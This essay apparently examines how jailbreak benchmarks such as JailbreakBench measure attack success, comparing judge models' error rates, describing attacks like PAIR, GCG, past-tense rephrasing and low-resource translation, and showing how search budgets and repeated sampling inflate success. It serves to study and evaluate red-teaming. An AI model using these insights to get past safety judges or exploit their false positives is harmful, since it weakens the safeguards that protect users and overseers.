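Chao and colleagues replaced JailbreakBench's judge between the first version of their paper and the NeurIPS version. Of the three attacks that both versions tested on Vicuna, PAIR had the highest success rate in the first version and the lowest in the NeurIPS version. The new judge probably explains much of the change.

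### How Chao and colleagues chose the judge

A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, and its false negative rate is the share of successful attacks that it misses.

For the first version, Chao and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels on 100 examples and chose Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta. It agreed with the human labels 76% of the time. Its false positive rate was 7% and its false negative rate was 47%, so it rarely counted a failed attack as successful but missed almost half of the successful ones.

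The NeurIPS version tested the judges on a larger set of examples. Three experts labeled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts. They agreed with one another about 95% of the time, and the majority label counted as correct. Chao and colleagues added 100 benign examples that resemble harmful ones to see whether the judges would mistake them for jailbreaks.

| Judge | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
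|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Llama-3-70B beat GPT-4 by only one example out of 300, so the choice between them was practical. GPT-4 is expensive to query and OpenAI can change it, whereas anyone can download Llama-3-70B and repeat the scoring. Chao and colleagues also wanted a fairly low false positive rate, even if that lowered the success rates of all attacks. That is a better argument for Llama Guard, because Llama-3-70B has a higher false positive rate than Llama Guard and misses few successes.

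The test covers only some of the leaderboard's conditions. Chao and colleagues generated 160 of the 200 jailbreak prompts on Vicuna and none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They took all the requests from AdvBench and didn't include JB-Chat.

The 11.6% false positive rate also combines failed attacks with benign examples. The percentages in the table imply 110 successes and 190 failures, of which 100 were benign examples and 90 were failed attacks. Llama-3-70B wrongly labeled 22 of the 190 as successes. If all 22 were failed attacks, its false positive rate on attacks alone would be 24%, and if none were, it would be zero. The labels are public, so anyone could check how many of the 22 were attacks.

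### The same attacks under two judges

The table shows the success rates on Vicuna in the two versions of the paper.

| Attack | First version, Llama Guard | NeurIPS version, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82% | 69% |
| GCG | 58% | 80% |
| JB-Chat | 79% | 90% |

JB-Chat gives the cleanest comparison because it uses one fixed template and no search. If the requests and settings stayed the same, Vicuna should have given almost identical responses both times. Rerunning the models changes a rate by three points at most, so most of the 11-point rise must come from the judge. GCG's larger rise fits this explanation, since Llama Guard missed far more successes than Llama-3-70B did.

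PAIR's rate moved in the opposite direction, possibly because the attack overfit to the old judge. PAIR uses a judge during its search to tell whether a prompt has worked, and the example PAIR settings in Chao and colleagues' submission instructions use JailbreakBench's judge. If an attack keeps trying until a judge approves, some of its apparent successes will be the judge's false positives. If a judge has a 7% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it will approve at least one of ten failed responses about half the time.

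The early PAIR artifact for Vicuna fits this pattern, since the judge approved all 82 prompts in it. A different judge would probably reject some of them. The NeurIPS version forbids submissions from using the Llama-3-70B judge to prevent overfitting.

This evidence doesn't prove that overfitting caused the fall, because Chao and colleagues may have rerun PAIR for the NeurIPS version, which would have changed the prompts as well as the judge. Scoring the same archived responses with both judges would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompts.

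### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to work back from a recorded success rate to the true one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, FPR is the false positive rate and TPR, the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. The first term covers the successes that the judge catches, and the second covers the failures that it wrongly approves.

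PAIR's recorded rate on GPT-4 was 34%. With the error rates for Llama-3-70B, the true rate would be

a = (0.34 − 0.116) / (0.945 − 0.116) ≈ 0.27,

or about 27%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 68%. Below that the judge overstates an attack's success, and above it the judge understates it, so Prompt with Random Search's 78% on GPT-4 would become about 80%.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the judge's estimated error rates. If the false positive rate on failed attacks could be from 0% to 24%, PAIR's true success rate on GPT-4 could be from about 14% to 36%.

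The judge's false positive and false negative rates can't be the same for every leaderboard entry. A judge with an 11.6% false positive rate should record about 12 successes out of 100 even for an attack that never works. Yet GCG scored 3% on Llama-2, and PAIR and JB-Chat both scored 0%. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, a score of zero would happen only about four times in a million.

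The judge must therefore make fewer false positives on these responses, probably because most failed attacks on Llama-2 end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognize. Attacks can also submit no prompt for a behavior, which leaves no response to judge.

The formula also fails at the high end, for Llama Guard. A judge that detects only 53% of successes and has few false positives should not record a rate much above 53%, but Llama Guard recorded 79% for JB-Chat on Vicuna. It evidently detected a larger share of JB-Chat's successes than of those in the validation test.

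Errors that vary like this can make two models' recorded attack success rates differ when their true rates are the same. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. The recorded rates are 46% and 60% because more of the judge's mistakes on the second model are false positives.

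Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a finding by the developers of Prompt with Random Search that two of their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. The attack can also affect a judge's accuracy. Nonsense strings may make a model produce confused answers that a judge takes for compliance, which would inflate the success rates of attacks like GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack, which Chao and colleagues' table doesn't do.

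### How many tries an attack gets

Even with a perfect judge, an attack can raise its success rate by trying more often. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that if each try has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time. PAIR's default limit on JailbreakBench is also 90 queries. PAIR learns from earlier failures, so its tries aren't independent and the formula is only a rough guide.

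Sampling a model repeatedly can produce a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B, and none succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the strictest of their three judges found at least one success for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand gave 42%.

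Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result with another list of 160 requests. When they sampled 50 answers to each plain request at a high temperature, the success rate on Llama-2-7B was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though under a different judge. A high rate was easier to reach because some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, a sophisticated jailbreak should have to beat repeating the plain request the same number of times.

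JailbreakBench scores a single response to each archived prompt, so an attacker can't submit 100 answers and keep the best. But it doesn't limit the search for that prompt, and a longer search has more chances to find one that works every time. A higher rate can come from a better method or just from a longer search.

Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a fictional scenario. Rewriting had a success rate of 64% and the fictional scenario 32% when rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request and the fictional scenario only one. When each could generate at most five, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. They had also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

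In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in attacks that take several turns of conversation. When they gave five such attacks the same limits on turns, retries and queries, some lost much of their advantage.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of tries instead of reporting a single rate. Researchers could draw this plot for PAIR using the query counts in JailbreakBench's archive, but not for attacks whose submitters left the counts out.

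### How far apart judges can be

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests and three judges. The judges' results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, with a success rate of 96.0%. It ranked last, at 2.7%, under a stricter judge, Qwen3-30B with instructions to score how specific and convincing an answer is.

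The responses help explain the gap. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected responses just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

This is an extreme case, and JailbreakBench's judge isn't nearly as crude as keyword matching. Chao and colleagues had already rejected a similar rule, which agreed with their experts only 56% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the Qwen3 judge in their setting and don't claim statistical significance. The attack that ranked first under that judge also used Qwen3-30B to write its prompts, so the judge and the attack weren't fully independent.

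No fixed adjustment could convert one judge's rates into another's, because the judges differed in more than strictness. For the fictional-scenario attack, a classifier from an earlier study labeled no attempts as successful, while the Qwen3 judge rated 37.3% as successful.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested JailbreakBench's judging instructions more directly, alongside five other evaluators. One of its two sets of human-labeled responses, JailbreakQR, is close to the leaderboard's conditions. Its 400 examples come from the same four models, and its five attacks include all four from the NeurIPS paper.

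JailbreakBench's instructions had the lowest F1 score on this set, 81.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of "success" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of real successes that the judge detects. The best evaluator, JADES, scored 92.5% by splitting each harmful request into smaller questions and scoring the response on each one.

On the other set, which excludes refusals and is therefore harder, verdicts made with JailbreakBench's instructions were right 85.5% of the time, but their precision was only 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that about 30 of the 85 "success" verdicts were wrong and that 18 of the 73 actual successes were missed. Many of these errors canceled out, so the overall success rate would still have looked reasonable, at 26% instead of the true 22%.

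These results don't give the error rates of the leaderboard's judge, because Mu ran the instructions on a Qwen model at a temperature of 1, not on Llama-3-70B. JailbreakQR also counts partial successes as successes, while JailbreakBench's instructions require specific details, so some of the disagreement could come from different definitions of success.

JADES may have had an advantage on JailbreakQR because the same researchers created both. Their paper, *JADES* (2025), reports 98.5% agreement with human labels on that set, compared with 92.3% in Mu's test. But JADES also came first on the other set, which a different team made.

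Clearer criteria can help judges agree. In *GuidedBench* (2026), detailed guidelines for each request cut the variance between evaluators by at least 76%. JailbreakBench gives its judge the same general instructions for all 100 requests.

### One rate or a range of rates?

Many attacks have settings that change how well they work, and a paper may report only the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR on Mistral-7B with three different instructions for the attacking model and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The best of the nine combinations succeeded on 69% of 100 HarmBench requests, but the average was 39.7%. Different settings worked on different requests, so at least one combination succeeded for 88% of them.

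They propose reporting the best rate, the average, and the share of requests on which at least one setting worked. This last, combined figure is the most useful to a defender, since a real attacker can try several settings. The average depends on which settings a researcher includes, and the 39.7% includes one-round searches that a determined attacker would have little reason to use. But the combined figure can be inflated by false positives, because every extra setting gives the judge another chance to make one.

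A JailbreakBench entry gives one rate, and submitters don't have to show how the attack does with other settings.

### Scoring the archive again

JailbreakBench addresses doubts about the judge mainly through its public archive. Anyone can use a better judge to rescore the stored responses, including those from commercial models that have since changed. Chao and colleagues say they are open to replacing the judge again. They also reserve the right to check submissions by hand and flag entries with many false positives.

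Hand checks like these mostly correct rates that are too high, because an entry would not attract the same attention if the judge had missed its successes.

Rescoring old responses with a new judge can't undo the original judge's effect on the search. Suppose PAIR stopped on its fifth query because a lenient judge approved the response. A stricter judge might reject that response and count the request as a failure, although PAIR might have found a working prompt on its sixth query. In that case, the new rate would understate PAIR's success with a good judge. The rate would also be too low if the attacker left a behavior blank because the original judge missed a success. Correcting these errors requires running the attack again. Changing the judge also doesn't correct for unequal search budgets.

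### Comparisons that hold up

The safest comparisons are between attacks on the same model in the NeurIPS table, where the requests, system prompt, response length and judge are the same. Even there, only large gaps are reliable. The judge would have to be wrong about most of the responses to create the gap between GCG's 3% and Prompt with Random Search's 90% on Llama-2. But the gap between GCG's 80% and JB-Chat's 90% on Vicuna could easily come from judge error. If both attacks really worked 90% of the time, a judge that missed 15% of GCG's successes and 5% of JB-Chat's would create a gap of nine points.

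Comparisons between models are weaker, because the system prompts differ and Chao and colleagues' validation included no prompts generated on the GPT models. Rates from the two versions of the paper are comparable only if the same judge scores both sets of responses.

Rates from other papers need the most care, even when those papers use JailbreakBench's requests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that rephrases requests in the past tense, which reportedly succeeded on 88.0% of the benchmark's requests. That rate is for GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge and up to 20 attempts per request. It doesn't show that the attack is stronger than Prompt with Random Search, which scored 78% on an older GPT-4 under a different judge.

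To get comparable figures, Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Success rates on GPT-5.1 alone ranged from 0% to 94%. But the researchers kept each attack's original search settings, so some of that range could still come from differences in search effort.
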